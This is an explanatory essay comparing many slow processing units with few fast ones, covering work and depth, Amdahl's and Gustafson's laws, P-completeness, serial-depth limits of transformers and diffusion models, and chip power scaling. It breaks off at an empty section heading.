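# Many slow processing units or few fast ones, and the comparison with neurons

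## Operations per second and the length of the longest chain

Parallel computing spreads one computation over many processing units that run at the same time, while serial computing runs the steps one after another on a single unit. Large computers and the brain both mix the two. An engineer can get the same number of operations per second from many slow units or a few fast ones. The choice doesn't affect how long some tasks take, but for others it changes the time by a factor of a thousand or more.

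The choice between many slow units and a few fast ones interests people outside engineering because brains and chips differ so much in this respect. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, which rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a chip runs through billions of clock cycles in the same time. Some writers infer from this gap how fast a machine could think. Whether that inference is valid depends on how many of the operations have to wait for one another, which a total of operations per second doesn't measure.

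### Rates, delays and chains

A unit is a processor core (the part of a chip that executes a stream of instructions), a whole chip or a neuron, depending on the comparison, that carries out operations side by side with others of its kind. The clock rate of a chip is the number of timing cycles it goes through per second, in hertz. A chip can complete fewer or more useful operations per second than its clock rate. The CDC 6600, a supercomputer that Control Data Corporation released in 1964, ran at 10 million cycles per second and completed about 2 million instructions per second, or one every five cycles. Many later processors can complete more than one instruction per cycle because they start several at once.

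Throughput is the number of operations or finished results that a whole system completes per second. Latency is the time from the start of one operation or request to its result. Adding a second identical machine doubles the throughput without changing the latency of each request.

*Parallel Algorithms*, a textbook chapter by Blelloch and Maggs, describes a computation by its work and depth, whereas throughput and latency describe the machine. Work is the total number of operations. Depth, also called serial depth, span or the critical path, is the number of operations in the longest chain in which each needs the result of the one before. Work divided by depth gives the parallelism, roughly the number of units that the computation can keep busy.

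A clerk who adds sixteen numbers by keeping a running total performs 15 additions, each of which needs the total before it. The work (the number of operations) and the depth (the length of the longest chain of dependent operations) are therefore both 15. Blelloch and Maggs instead add the numbers in pairs, with eight additions at the same time, then four on the results, then two, then one. The work is still 15, but the depth is now 4. For *n* numbers, where *n* is a power of two, the work is *n* − 1 and the depth is log₂ *n*, so adding about a million numbers takes a chain of only 20 additions. Depth depends on the method as well as the task, and a programmer can often reduce it.

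Adding units cannot make a computation finish before its longest chain does. Lecture notes from Princeton University state that the running time on *p* processors is at least the work divided by *p*, and also at least the span, the length of the longest chain, however large *p* is. Suppose four units, each doing one addition a second, add 16 numbers in pairs. The eight additions of the first round take two seconds, and the three later rounds take one second each, for a total of five seconds. In the last round, three of the four units are idle. A single unit four times as fast does the 15 additions in 3.75 seconds.

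### Two machines with the same total

The gap between operations per second and the length of the longest chain widens with the number of units. A machine with 1,000 units that each perform 1 million operations a second has the same throughput as a machine with a single unit that performs 1 billion.

Give each of them a million operations that do not depend on one another, say the squaring of a million separate numbers. On the first machine every unit squares 1,000 numbers, which takes a thousandth of a second, or 1 millisecond. The fast unit squares all million in 1 millisecond too. Now give each machine one number and a million operations to apply to it in turn, each to the result of the last. On the first machine only one unit ever has anything to do, and it needs a full second. The fast unit again needs 1 millisecond. Between these two extremes lie tasks with several chains:

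| A million operations, in the form of | 1,000 slow units | One fast unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 independent operations | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| 1,000 separate chains of 1,000 | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| 100 separate chains of 10,000 | 10 ms | 1 ms |
| One chain of 1,000,000 | 1,000 ms | 1 ms |

The two machines tie only when there is enough parallel work to keep every slow unit busy. Even in the first row, they differ in latency. The fast unit delivers its first result after a billionth of a second, while the slow units deliver their first thousand results together after a millionth of a second.

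The table makes the first machine look faster than it would be, because it leaves out the time needed to pass results between units. Blelloch and Maggs describe an idealised computer in which every processor can reach any word of a shared memory in a single step, and they concede that no real machine can do this. Real units exchange messages, and the network delays a chain each time it moves from one unit to another.

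### Who can imitate whom

The fast unit can do whatever the thousand slow ones do, in the same time, by performing one operation for each of them in turn. It moves all thousand forward by one step in a millionth of a second, then starts the next round. It needs enough memory to keep the state of every unit it stands in for, and to hold back the results of each round until the round is over, so that no unit reads a value too early. Control Data built this method into the hardware of its 6000 series, which included the CDC 6600. These machines nominally had ten peripheral processors, but all ten took turns using one set of logic circuits. The logic was so much faster than the memory of the time that ten separate memories could share it.

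A thousand slow units cannot in general replace one fast unit, because 999 of them have nothing to work on until the remaining one has finished its step. In principle, a machine could avoid a long chain of steps by storing the right output for every possible input in a table and looking up the answer. The chain would then grow only in proportion to the length of the input, but the table would grow exponentially. For an input of 300 bits, it would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) excludes such tables by counting only computations whose size stays within reasonable bounds.

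Without such tables, some chains seem impossible to shorten. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that certain problems are inherently serial, and that such problems arise in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making. The general claim has strong support but no complete proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorems ruling out a short chain for some easily stated planning problems rest on widely believed conjectures.

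One fast unit is thus at least as good as several slow ones with the same total operations per second, and often better. Engineers still build many slow units because, as course notes from the University of Washington explain, using several simpler, slower cores limits a chip's power use and therefore its heat.

### Neurons and spikes

A neuron, or nerve cell, typically has a cell body, branching fibres called dendrites that receive signals, and one longer fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. Most neurons send signals as spikes, which are electrical pulses of about a millisecond that travel along the axon in nearly the same form whatever triggered them. The axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. A neuron may receive signals through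 thousands of synapses. It fires when enough excitation reaches it within a short time, and then needs a brief recovery before it responds normally again.

Brains process information in serial steps as well as in parallel. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* gives the example of a tennis player returning a ball. Signals travel from the eye to the brain, then to the spinal cord, then to the muscles of the legs, trunk and arms, and each stage can respond to the ball only after it receives a signal from the previous one. Processing within each stage is parallel. The moving ball, for example, excites many cells in the retina, each of which has many connections.

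### Tokens and forward passes

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. To write, the model passes all the text so far through a stack of layers and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass, and in the standard arrangement it yields one token. The layers have to run in order, but most of the arithmetic inside a layer consists of multiplications that do not depend on one another and sums that a machine can pair off like the sixteen numbers above. The forward passes also form a chain, because each one needs the token that the previous one produced.

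Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to count the steps in a small network with one input, two layers of four artificial neurons and one output. The first layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer takes 4, because each artificial neuron multiplies each of its four inputs by a weight (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output takes 3, a multiplication and two rounds of addition. The depth is therefore 9 steps, although the network performs 47 operations in all.

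The same method, applied to Google's Gemma 3 27B, gives a depth of at most 11,662 for one forward pass at the maximum text length the model accepts. The model has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the usual rough count is one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or about 54 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. That is more than four million operations for every link in the longest chain, so a forward pass suits a machine with very many processing units.

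Developers have lengthened the chain mainly by having models write more tokens before they answer, rather than by making each pass deeper. A model with the depth of Gemma 3 27B that writes 10,000 tokens performs up to 117 million dependent steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) finds that the depth of a pass closely follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly in recent years. It puts no open-source model that reasons in text above 17,000 steps per pass. The evidence for closed models is thinner. The paper cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

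### What counts as one operation

These counts depend on what a single step may contain. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, another of Google's models. This is not directly comparable with the ceiling of 17,000, because Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step, a more generous rule than Brown-Cohen and colleagues used, and because the higher figure is an upper limit from an automatic analyser. If definitions can shift the count by thousands even for programs whose every operation is known, a comparison between a chip and a brain is much less reliable.

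For a transistor, an operation is one switch between on and off. A simple logic gate takes about four transistors, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers takes thousands of gates. For a processor core, an operation is an instruction, such as that whole multiplication, and may take several cycles. For a neuron, the obvious candidate is the spike, but how much computation a spike represents depends on how the neuron is described. If a neuron fires only when two pulses arrive together, it acts like a logical "and", and its spike counts as the operation of a single gate. A simple model neuron with 1,000 synapses multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. This takes 1,000 multiplications, 999 additions and one comparison, or 2,000 operations. The depth of the calculation, meaning its longest chain of dependent steps, is only 12, because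 the multiplications take one step, the paired additions ten and the comparison one. A core that does one thing at a time therefore needs 2,000 steps for each spike of the model neuron, while a chip with a thousand multipliers working in parallel needs 12.

A real neuron may do more than the model, and part of what it does may not be digital. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), an essay on the mathematician John von Neumann's comparison of computers with nervous systems, quotes the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who call the brain "a massively parallel analog machine". The essay replies that they overstate the importance of analog features in von Neumann's own account. If the Churchlands are right about the brain, a spike would not equal an exact number of digital operations, and the number needed to imitate it would depend on the chosen precision.

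The claim that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people starts from the ratio of switching rates to spiking rates. Comparing speeds of thought also requires knowing how many sequential machine steps are equivalent to one spike, and how long a chain of steps each system needs to reach an answer. Brains and programs need not use the same method. If a brain reached a conclusion through a chain of 100 spikes, and a program reached it through a chain of 100 million operations, the program would need units a million times faster than neurons just to match the brain's speed.

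## Theory: how far numbers can replace speed

Adding processing units saves time only on the part of a task that they can take over. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, used this point in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) to defend the single fast processor against machines made of many. In one of his physics examples, a simulation sweeps across a grid of points along one axis and then along another. Processors arranged to suit the first sweep have to rearrange all the stored points for the second.

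### Amdahl's law

As Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, retell the argument, Amdahl assumed that a fraction of a program's running time divides perfectly among any number of processors and that the rest does not divide at all. He gave no equation, but one follows quickly. Let a task take one hour on one unit. Let *f* be the parallel fraction, the share of that hour that can spread over many units, and *N* the number of units. The serial part takes 1 − *f* hours whatever *N* is, and the parallel part takes *f*/*N* hours. The speed-up, which is the old time divided by the new, is therefore

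speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

If *f* is 0.95, the hour consists of 3 serial minutes and 57 divisible ones. Nineteen units cut the 57 minutes to 3, so the task takes 6 minutes and the speed-up is 10. With a thousand units, the task takes 3 minutes and about 3 seconds, a speed-up of 19.6. Adding units doesn't shorten the 3 serial minutes, so the speed-up never passes 20. If *f* is 0.99, the limit is 100, but the speed-up approaches it slowly. Hill and Marty give a speed-up of 14 on 16 cores, 39 on 64, 72 on 256 and 91 on 1,024.

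A faster unit shortens both parts of the task. At *f* = 0.95, one unit 21 times as fast as the originals beats any number of them. Under the same law, splitting a fixed total of operations per second among slower units makes the task take longer. A thousand units that each run at a thousandth of the speed of one fast unit take 51 times as long as the fast unit when *f* is 0.95, 11 times as long when it is 0.99, and twice as long when it is 0.999. Hill and Marty apply the law to chips and find that one powerful core among many small ones can be worth the chip resources it uses.

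### Gustafson's reply

In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government research centre, published timings that seemed to exceed Amdahl's limit. His paper *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* reported speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The three programs calculated the stress in a beam, the motion of surface waves and an unstable fluid flow. Their serial shares were 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA report, the Sandia group won a $1,000 award, and within days major newspapers suggested that a basic law of computing had been overturned.

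The law had survived, because the two men measured the serial share on different runs. Amdahl's share is a fraction of the time that one processor would take. Gustafson's, as *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains, is a fraction of the time that the parallel machine takes. Suppose a run on *N* units lasts an hour, of which a share *s* is serial and all the units are busy for the rest. A single unit would need *s* hours for the serial part and *N*(1 − *s*) hours for the other. The speed-up is the sum of the two, which simplifies to

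speed-up = *N* − (*N* − 1)*s*

For 1,024 units and *s* = 0.004, this comes to 1,020. The serial part is only about four millionths of the 1,020 hours the single unit would need, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives 1,020.

The share is so small because Gustafson let the problem grow with the machine. He argued that people who get a larger computer rarely use it to solve the same problem faster. They use a finer grid or a larger region, which adds parallel work but barely changes the serial part, such as loading the program. *Development of parallel methods for a 1024-processor hypercube* reports speedups for problems in wave mechanics, fluid dynamics and structural analysis. The 1,024 processors were 502 to 637 times as fast as one when each problem kept its size, and 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast when it grew in proportion to the number of processors. If serial work alone explains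 the lower figures, a serial share of a thousandth or less left between a third and half of the machine's capacity unused.

Amdahl's law describes how soon *N* units can finish a given task, and Gustafson's law describes how much larger a task they can finish in a given time. A weather service with a thousand extra processors can cover a larger region within the same hour, but it can't use them to forecast much further ahead, because each simulated minute starts from the result of the one before. Amdahl's law is the relevant one for a single train of thought, because the question there is how soon the answer arrives.

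### Work, depth and Brent's bound

Both laws recognise only two kinds of work, the perfectly divisible and the indivisible. Most programs lie between these extremes, and work and depth describe them better. Work divided by *N* and depth each set a floor under the running time on *N* units. The mathematician Richard Brent showed in 1974 that the time need not exceed their sum:

larger of (work/*N*) and depth ≤ time ≤ work/*N* + depth

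The upper limit follows from sorting the operations into rounds. The first round holds every operation that needs no earlier result, the second holds those that need results only from the first, and so on. The number of rounds equals the depth. If a round has *w* operations, *N* units finish it in *w*/*N* steps, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one step per round, and so less than the depth in total. The whole computation therefore takes less than the total number of operations divided by *N*, plus the depth. No schedule can take less time than either of these two numbers, and their sum is at most twice the larger, so this schedule never takes more than twice the best possible time, apart from the time spent passing results between units.

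Tasks with almost the same amount of work can differ greatly in depth. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions in 10 rounds, for a depth of 10, while a chain of 1,024 dependent steps has a depth of 1,024.

| Number of units | Sum of 1,024 numbers | Chain of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 steps | 1,024 steps |
| 32 | 36 steps | 1,024 steps |
| 512 | 10 steps | 1,024 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 10 steps | 1,024 steps |

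With 32 units, the sum takes 36 steps, within the bounds of 32 and 42. Adding units beyond 512 changes neither column.

### Chains with a shortcut

Some problems can be solved in parallel even though the usual program for them works step by step. For example, a program might track a bank balance over 1,024 months by multiplying it by an interest factor each month and adding a deposit, so that each balance depends on the previous one. But multiplying by *a* and adding *b*, then multiplying by *c* and adding *d*, has the same effect as multiplying by *ac* and adding *bc* + *d*. A machine can therefore merge the months in pairs before computing any balance, then merge the pairs, and reach a single rule for the whole period after 10 rounds. If the bank also charged a fee that depended on the last digits of the balance, no such compact rule would cover two months together, and this method wouldn't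 work.

Extra units can still help with an irregular chain by guessing. In their discussion of simulated decisions, Liu and colleagues mention that a machine can generate a complete history at random and check all its steps in parallel. But the number of histories it has to try grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so extra units can replace speed this way only for very short chains. If each step has two equally likely outcomes, a chain of 20 steps takes about a million guesses and a chain of 100 steps takes about 10³⁰.

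### P-completeness

Complexity theorists study how much time and memory problems require, including whether any method for solving a problem has a short chain of dependent steps. The class P contains the problems that one unit can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, *n*. The class NC contains the problems that can be solved efficiently in parallel, by a method whose depth grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of *n*, on a number of units that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm to base two is about 20, and its square is about 400.

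Every problem in NC is also in P. Most theorists believe the reverse is false, but the question is still open. Their main evidence is a group of problems called P-complete. A problem in P is P-complete if a program with very little memory can rewrite every other problem in P as a case of it. This rewriting can be done efficiently in parallel, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give fast parallel methods for every problem in P.

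The standard example is the circuit value problem. The input is a diagram of logic gates together with the bits on its input wires, and the task is to find the output bit. One unit can evaluate the gates in order. Skipping ahead is difficult because a late gate may depend on everything before it, and because a diagram of gates can represent the run of any program in P. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) lists other examples, including linear programming, which looks for the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, and deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence. Nobody has found a short parallel method for any of these problems or proved that none exists.

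The definition of NC is too coarse to show how much a problem would gain from more units on a real machine. A problem that takes *n* steps on one unit and, at best, √*n* steps on many is outside NC, but if *n* is a trillion, the many units would be a million times as fast. A problem in NC may gain little from any number of units that an engineer could build, because a method with a very short chain may need *n*² units, or a trillion for an input of a million bits.

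### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to AI in a paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They use circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC*ⁱ* if such circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of *n* and a depth that grows in proportion to (log *n*)*ⁱ*. The union of these classes, TC, contains the same problems as NC because each TC*ⁱ* is contained in NC*ⁱ⁺¹*, the next class for circuits built from two-input gates (*LED*, 2026).

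The paper defines a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside TC. Its hypothesis is that progress on tasks such as reasoning and decision-making requires more serial computation, and that parallel computation alone will not suffice. The division between serial and parallel problems assumes that TC and P differ, and the paper acknowledges that it would not hold if someone proved them equal.

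Its simplest example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that updates in steps. At each step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours read 000, 100 or 111 from left to right, and otherwise becomes 1. With a suitable starting row, this rule can imitate any computer program. If the imitation is efficient, a general shortcut for computing a distant row would also be a shortcut for running the program.

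Rule 110 also shows that an "inherently serial" problem can still include work that can be divided among units. To find the state of one cell after 1,000 updates, a program has to compute a triangle of exactly a million cells, whose widest row has 1,999. One unit needs a million steps, while 1,999 units can compute each row at once and finish in 1,000 steps, a thousand times faster. Adding more units doesn't help further, and only faster units can shorten the time those 1,000 steps take.

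The same reasoning applies to moving bodies. Physicists have designed a computer made of billiard balls that bounce off one another and off walls, so a program that could predict every arrangement of balls without following the collisions could also predict the result of every computation. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about mathematical questions. A school word problem is a graph of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, so it resembles the circuit value problem with arithmetic in place of logic. This example is weaker support because a school problem has only a handful of steps, and a theory about what happens as problems grow without limit has little bearing on problems that short.

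The paper proves that if TC and P differ, every efficiently parallel rule for making sequential decisions does arbitrarily badly in some cases. In the proof, an agent sees a circuit and a separate chain of gates, chooses one of the two, and then picks gates from it. Its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked, provided that every gate it picked outputs 1. If an efficiently parallel rule always chose nearly as well as possible, a program could run it in parallel on the same circuit paired with chains of every length. The rule's choices would then reveal roughly how deep the circuit's deepest gate with output 1 is. But even approximating that depth is P-complete, so no efficiently parallel program can do it if TC and P differ.

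Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these claims. Their arguments concern the worst case, and a parallel method may handle most of the cases that arise in practice. Neuroscientists argue that a brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row when it recognises something, which suggests that a short chain of steps can do a lot on everyday cases. An approximate answer may also be easier to reach in parallel and good enough to use, although the decision theorem shows that some problems are hard even to approximate this way. The hypothesis does not extend to problems whose total work grows exponentially, because the amount of work is likely to become an obstacle before the depth does. They add that researchers still need to measure how serial real tasks are.

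One experiment they cite compares depth with width in networks that learned to control simulated bodies. On the most complex of three tasks, controlling a humanoid figure, a network with 8 layers of 256 artificial neurons outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096, even though the wider network has roughly a hundred times as many connections between its layers. The result fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the task lies outside TC, and a deeper network may simply be easier to train for this purpose.

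### Transformers in one pass and in many

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their layers use attention, an operation that lets each token draw on many others at once. Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, a width that grows polynomially and numbers of limited precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass. TC⁰ is the class of problems that majority circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input. *LED* adds that constant precision tightens the limit to AC⁰, which has no majority gates.

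A constant depth is consistent with the thousands of steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count, because the two measures differ only in what they count as one step. A majority gate can take in the whole text at once, while their circuits combine two numbers at a time, so their depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length. For Gemma 3 27B, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* steps for a text of *T* tokens. Making the text 1,024 times as long adds 200 steps to the bound for one pass, but the chain that a task requires may also become 1,024 times as long.

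Suppose a model reads a list of shuffles of five cups and must give the cups' final order. A person would update the order once per shuffle. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, so a machine can also merge them in pairs, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds for *n* shuffles. A fixed number of rounds seems to be too few for long lists. A table with the answer to every list would avoid the rounds, but there are 120 possible shuffles, so it would need 120 to the power *n* entries. If theorists are right that no better method works in a fixed number of rounds, any given transformer will fail in a single pass once the list is long enough. The problem is in TC, so one forward pass would then be much more limited than efficient parallel computation in general.

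Writing out intermediate steps lifts the limit, because each pass can build on the results of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can solve every problem in P if the number of tokens it writes may grow as a power of the problem's size. *LED* reports that a transformer stays in TC⁰ if it writes only a number of tokens proportional to log *n*. According to Svete and Sabharwal, tasks like the cups require a number of tokens proportional to *n*.

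The gain in power requires more time. Liu and colleagues consider a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the model processes all positions in parallel and takes 96 steps, one per layer. Writing a text of the same length takes 96 steps for each token, or 3,145,728 in total.

Transformers have short passes by design. They displaced recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a state from each token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that every path through a recurrent network moves either up a layer or on to the next token. When a network of 96 layers reads a text, its longest chain therefore has about 96 steps plus one per token. Liu and colleagues give 96 steps per token of input, which is too high for reading. Even at the lower figure, the chain grows in proportion to the length of the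 text, unlike a transformer's. State-space models, a newer design, also carry a state forward, but many of them change it by a linear rule like that of the bank balance, so a machine can merge the steps and process the text in parallel. But the main designs of this kind are also confined to TC⁰ in one pass.

A larger transformer does not necessarily have a longer chain of sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their automatic analyser to calculate the length of this chain, called depth, for two models. A mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, had a depth of 4,096, while Gemma 3 1B, with about a billion parameters, had a depth of 5,728. The Gemma calculation assumed a longer text, but that explains only a few dozen steps of the difference. Most of the additional parameters in a larger model are arranged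 in parallel, so they increase what it can store and compute at each step without adding sequential steps.

### The dispute over diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise, or from a text in which every token is blank, and runs the same network many times, each time improving the whole output. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model whose network is in TC⁰ can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with an unlimited number of steps. Under those conditions the method is not truly serial, even though each run needs the output of the last.

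The proof starts from an earlier theorem on how fast such models converge. Apart from errors in the network itself, the gap between the model's output and the ideal output is roughly proportional to *d*/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps and *d* measures how many independent ways the output can vary. If *d* stays fixed as problems grow, a fixed number of steps is enough for the model to be right more than half the time. Running a constant-depth network a fixed number of times is still a constant-depth computation. A majority vote over enough copies with different random numbers then removes the errors. For each input length, a single choice of random numbers works for every input, though finding it may take exponential time.

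Liu and colleagues cite studies that offer some practical support. Image generators stopped improving after about 300 steps, and a language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. But the theorem requires *d* to stay fixed, and when a model writes out long reasoning, its output grows with the problem. The theorem also requires a network that has learned to remove noise accurately. Liu and colleagues grant that a network without this constraint could in principle use the same procedure to carry out any computation.

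Svete and Sabharwal examine masked diffusion, the kind that fills in blanks, and find that the limit comes from assumptions of this kind. Earlier analyses assumed that the model picks blanks at random and estimates every one of them perfectly from any partly filled text. Such a model must be able to fill in the final answer first, without intermediate results, so one pass of its network must be enough to solve the whole problem. If the model can instead choose which blanks to fill, it can do the easy parts first and build on them. Svete and Sabharwal prove that masked diffusion can then solve every problem that a transformer can solve by writing step by step. Their general construction needs no more steps than the transformer, but it needs much more room for text, which grows with the square of the length.

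Filling several blanks at once can also shorten the chain. In one of their illustrations, a model evaluates an arithmetic expression in three parallel steps instead of the eleven that token-by-token writing takes. With a number of steps proportional to log *n*, masked diffusion can solve problems such as that of the cups, which token-by-token writing cannot solve in the same number of steps if, as is widely assumed, TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (2025) reaches a similar result in terms of work and depth. A diffusion model that writes out its reasoning can match the smallest possible number of sequential steps, while the steps of a token-by-token model grow with the size of the circuit, that is, with the work.

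*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) claims that diffusion over continuous values can reach TC¹, one class above the limit Liu and colleagues set. Both results can hold if the network in the newer construction doesn't have to remove noise accurately, or if the number of steps grows with the problem. In either case, the disagreement is about which idealised model best represents the models developers train.

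*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives an upper limit of 23,571 sequential steps for one pass of Google's DiffusionGemma, 1.1 times the figure for the comparable token-by-token model. DiffusionGemma can use up to 48 passes on a block of text but normally stops after 12 to 16. Going by these upper limits, 12 to 16 passes form about as long a chain as the token-by-token model needs for 13 to 18 tokens, so the diffusion model has the shorter chain for any longer block.

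A shorter chain is useful only if the model can learn to exploit it. Svete and Sabharwal assume a planner that always picks the right blanks. They suspect that such planning will be difficult for transformers to learn, but they ran no experiments. They also expect no help from diffusion on P-complete problems if NC and P differ. On those problems the model would have to work step by step anyway, and an ordinary transformer would do so more efficiently because it can reuse stored results from earlier passes.

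## Chip design and the machines built

Almost every processor on sale has several cores, and the largest chips have thousands of small arithmetic units, even though in theory a few fast units do at least as well as many slow ones. A slow circuit uses less energy per operation, so designers accept that some units will sometimes be idle.

### Why slow circuits use less energy

A chip represents a 1 by charging a wire to the supply voltage and a 0 by draining it. The energy this takes is proportional to the wire's capacitance, which is the charge it holds per volt, and to the square of the voltage. The power that a chip spends on switching is therefore

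power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

where the capacitance counts only the wires that switch in a typical cycle.

A slower clock saves energy by allowing a chip to run at a lower voltage. At a lower voltage, a transistor passes less current and takes longer to charge the next wire. Signals on the circuit's slowest path must settle before the next clock tick for the results to be correct, so the clock has to be slower too. If the voltage stays the same, halving the clock rate halves the power but doubles the time needed for the same work, so it saves no energy. Chandrakasan, Potkonjak and colleagues (1995), in *Optimizing Power Using Transformations*, report that in one chip technology of the time, lowering the voltage from 5 volts to 2.9 doubled the delay. Energy per operation varies with the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.58², or about a third, of its original value.

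Anantha Chandrakasan and colleagues built the standard example of this effect in 1992, and Asanovic (2000) gives its figures. A small circuit adds and compares 8-bit numbers 40 million times a second at 5 volts. The designers replace it with two copies that take alternate inputs, each running at 20 megahertz (MHz) and 2.9 volts. The pair delivers as many results per second as the original. According to Vesterbacka, in *Low Power Electronics*, the pair's capacitance is 2.15 times the original's, more than double because the copies need extra wiring to share out the inputs and merge the outputs. The pair therefore uses 2.15 × 0.58² × 0.5, or 0.36, of the original's power.

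A second method, pipelining, gets nearly the same saving from one circuit. The designer puts a small store between the adder and the comparator, so that the adder can start on the next pair of numbers while the comparator handles the last sum. Each half then has a whole clock cycle for its step, so the voltage can drop without changing the clock rate. The two methods can also be combined. The table shows area and power as multiples of the original circuit's. The delays follow from the clock rates and the 25 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second) that *Low Power Design* (2017) gives for the original circuit.

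| Design | Clock | Voltage | Area | Power | Time for one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circuit | 40 MHz | 5 V | 1 | 1 | 25 ns |
| Two copies | 20 MHz | 2.9 V | 3.4 | 0.36 | 50 ns |
| One pipelined circuit | 40 MHz | 2.9 V | 1.3 | 0.39 | 50 ns |
| Two pipelined copies | 20 MHz | 2.0 V | 3.7 | 0.20 | 100 ns |

All four designs have the same throughput. The last one uses a fifth of the power, but each result takes four times as long to appear. If every addition needed the result of the one before, that design would complete only 10 million additions a second.

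Designers can sometimes save energy in such a chain too, by computing several outputs at a time. Chandrakasan and colleagues take a simple filter, a circuit that smooths a signal. Each output is the newest input plus a constant times the previous output, just as in the bank balance with monthly deposits. The circuit can compute two outputs at a time if it does six operations per pair instead of four. It then has twice as long for each step, so the voltage can fall to 2.9 volts, and the power drops by half despite the extra arithmetic. Power is lowest at three outputs at a time and rises beyond that, because larger groups need still more arithmetic.

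The result is much worse in their other example, the discrete cosine transform, a calculation used in compressing images. An efficient version takes 516 operations, with a longest chain of 11. The version with the shortest chain reduces that to 7, which lets the voltage fall from 5 volts to 3.25, but it takes 8,192 operations and uses more than 20 times as much power. Parallel hardware saves energy when the extra units share the existing work, but it can waste a lot of energy when using them requires extra operations.

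The supply voltage can usefully be lowered only so far. Every transistor has a threshold voltage, below which it counts as switched off, though a little current still leaks through. As the supply voltage nears the threshold, circuits become so slow that leakage during each cycle uses more energy than the switching. Transistors also differ slightly from one another, and at low voltages these differences have a large effect on speed. A chip with thousands of parallel paths has to allow for the slowest of them, so it needs more copies at a given voltage than the simple calculation suggests, and the most energy-efficient voltage is also higher.

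### Why clock rates stopped rising

For about three decades chip makers did not have to choose between more transistors and faster ones. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out the effects of shrinking a transistor and its voltages together. Suppose a new generation of chips cuts every length and voltage by 30 per cent. Each transistor then takes half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, and it switches in 30 per cent less time, so the clock can run about 40 per cent faster. A transistor's power is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and the clock speed. The capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the square of the voltage to about 0.5, so even with the faster clock each transistor uses half as much power as before. The chip's total power therefore stays the same with twice as many transistors.

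The scheme depends on lowering the threshold voltage along with the supply voltage, but leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. When transistors were large, the leakage was too small to matter. By the 90-nanometre generation, in the mid-2000s, it had become a large part of a chip's power, and designers could no longer cut the voltage at the old rate. If the voltage stays the same, the smaller capacitance and faster clock roughly cancel, so each transistor uses about as much power as before. Since each generation has twice as many transistors, the power of the whole chip doubles.

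From about 2004, manufacturers used the extra transistors for additional cores and gave up most of the extra speed. Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz (GHz) processor in 2004, and two decades later its fastest desktop chips reached about 6 GHz in short bursts. Ten more generations of 40 per cent gains would have multiplied the clock rate by almost 29. Woo and Lee, in *Extending Amdahl's Law for Energy-Efficient Computing in the Many-Core Era*, give a reason besides power for the move to more cores, which is that single cores had become ever harder to design and check for errors.

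### One large core or many small ones

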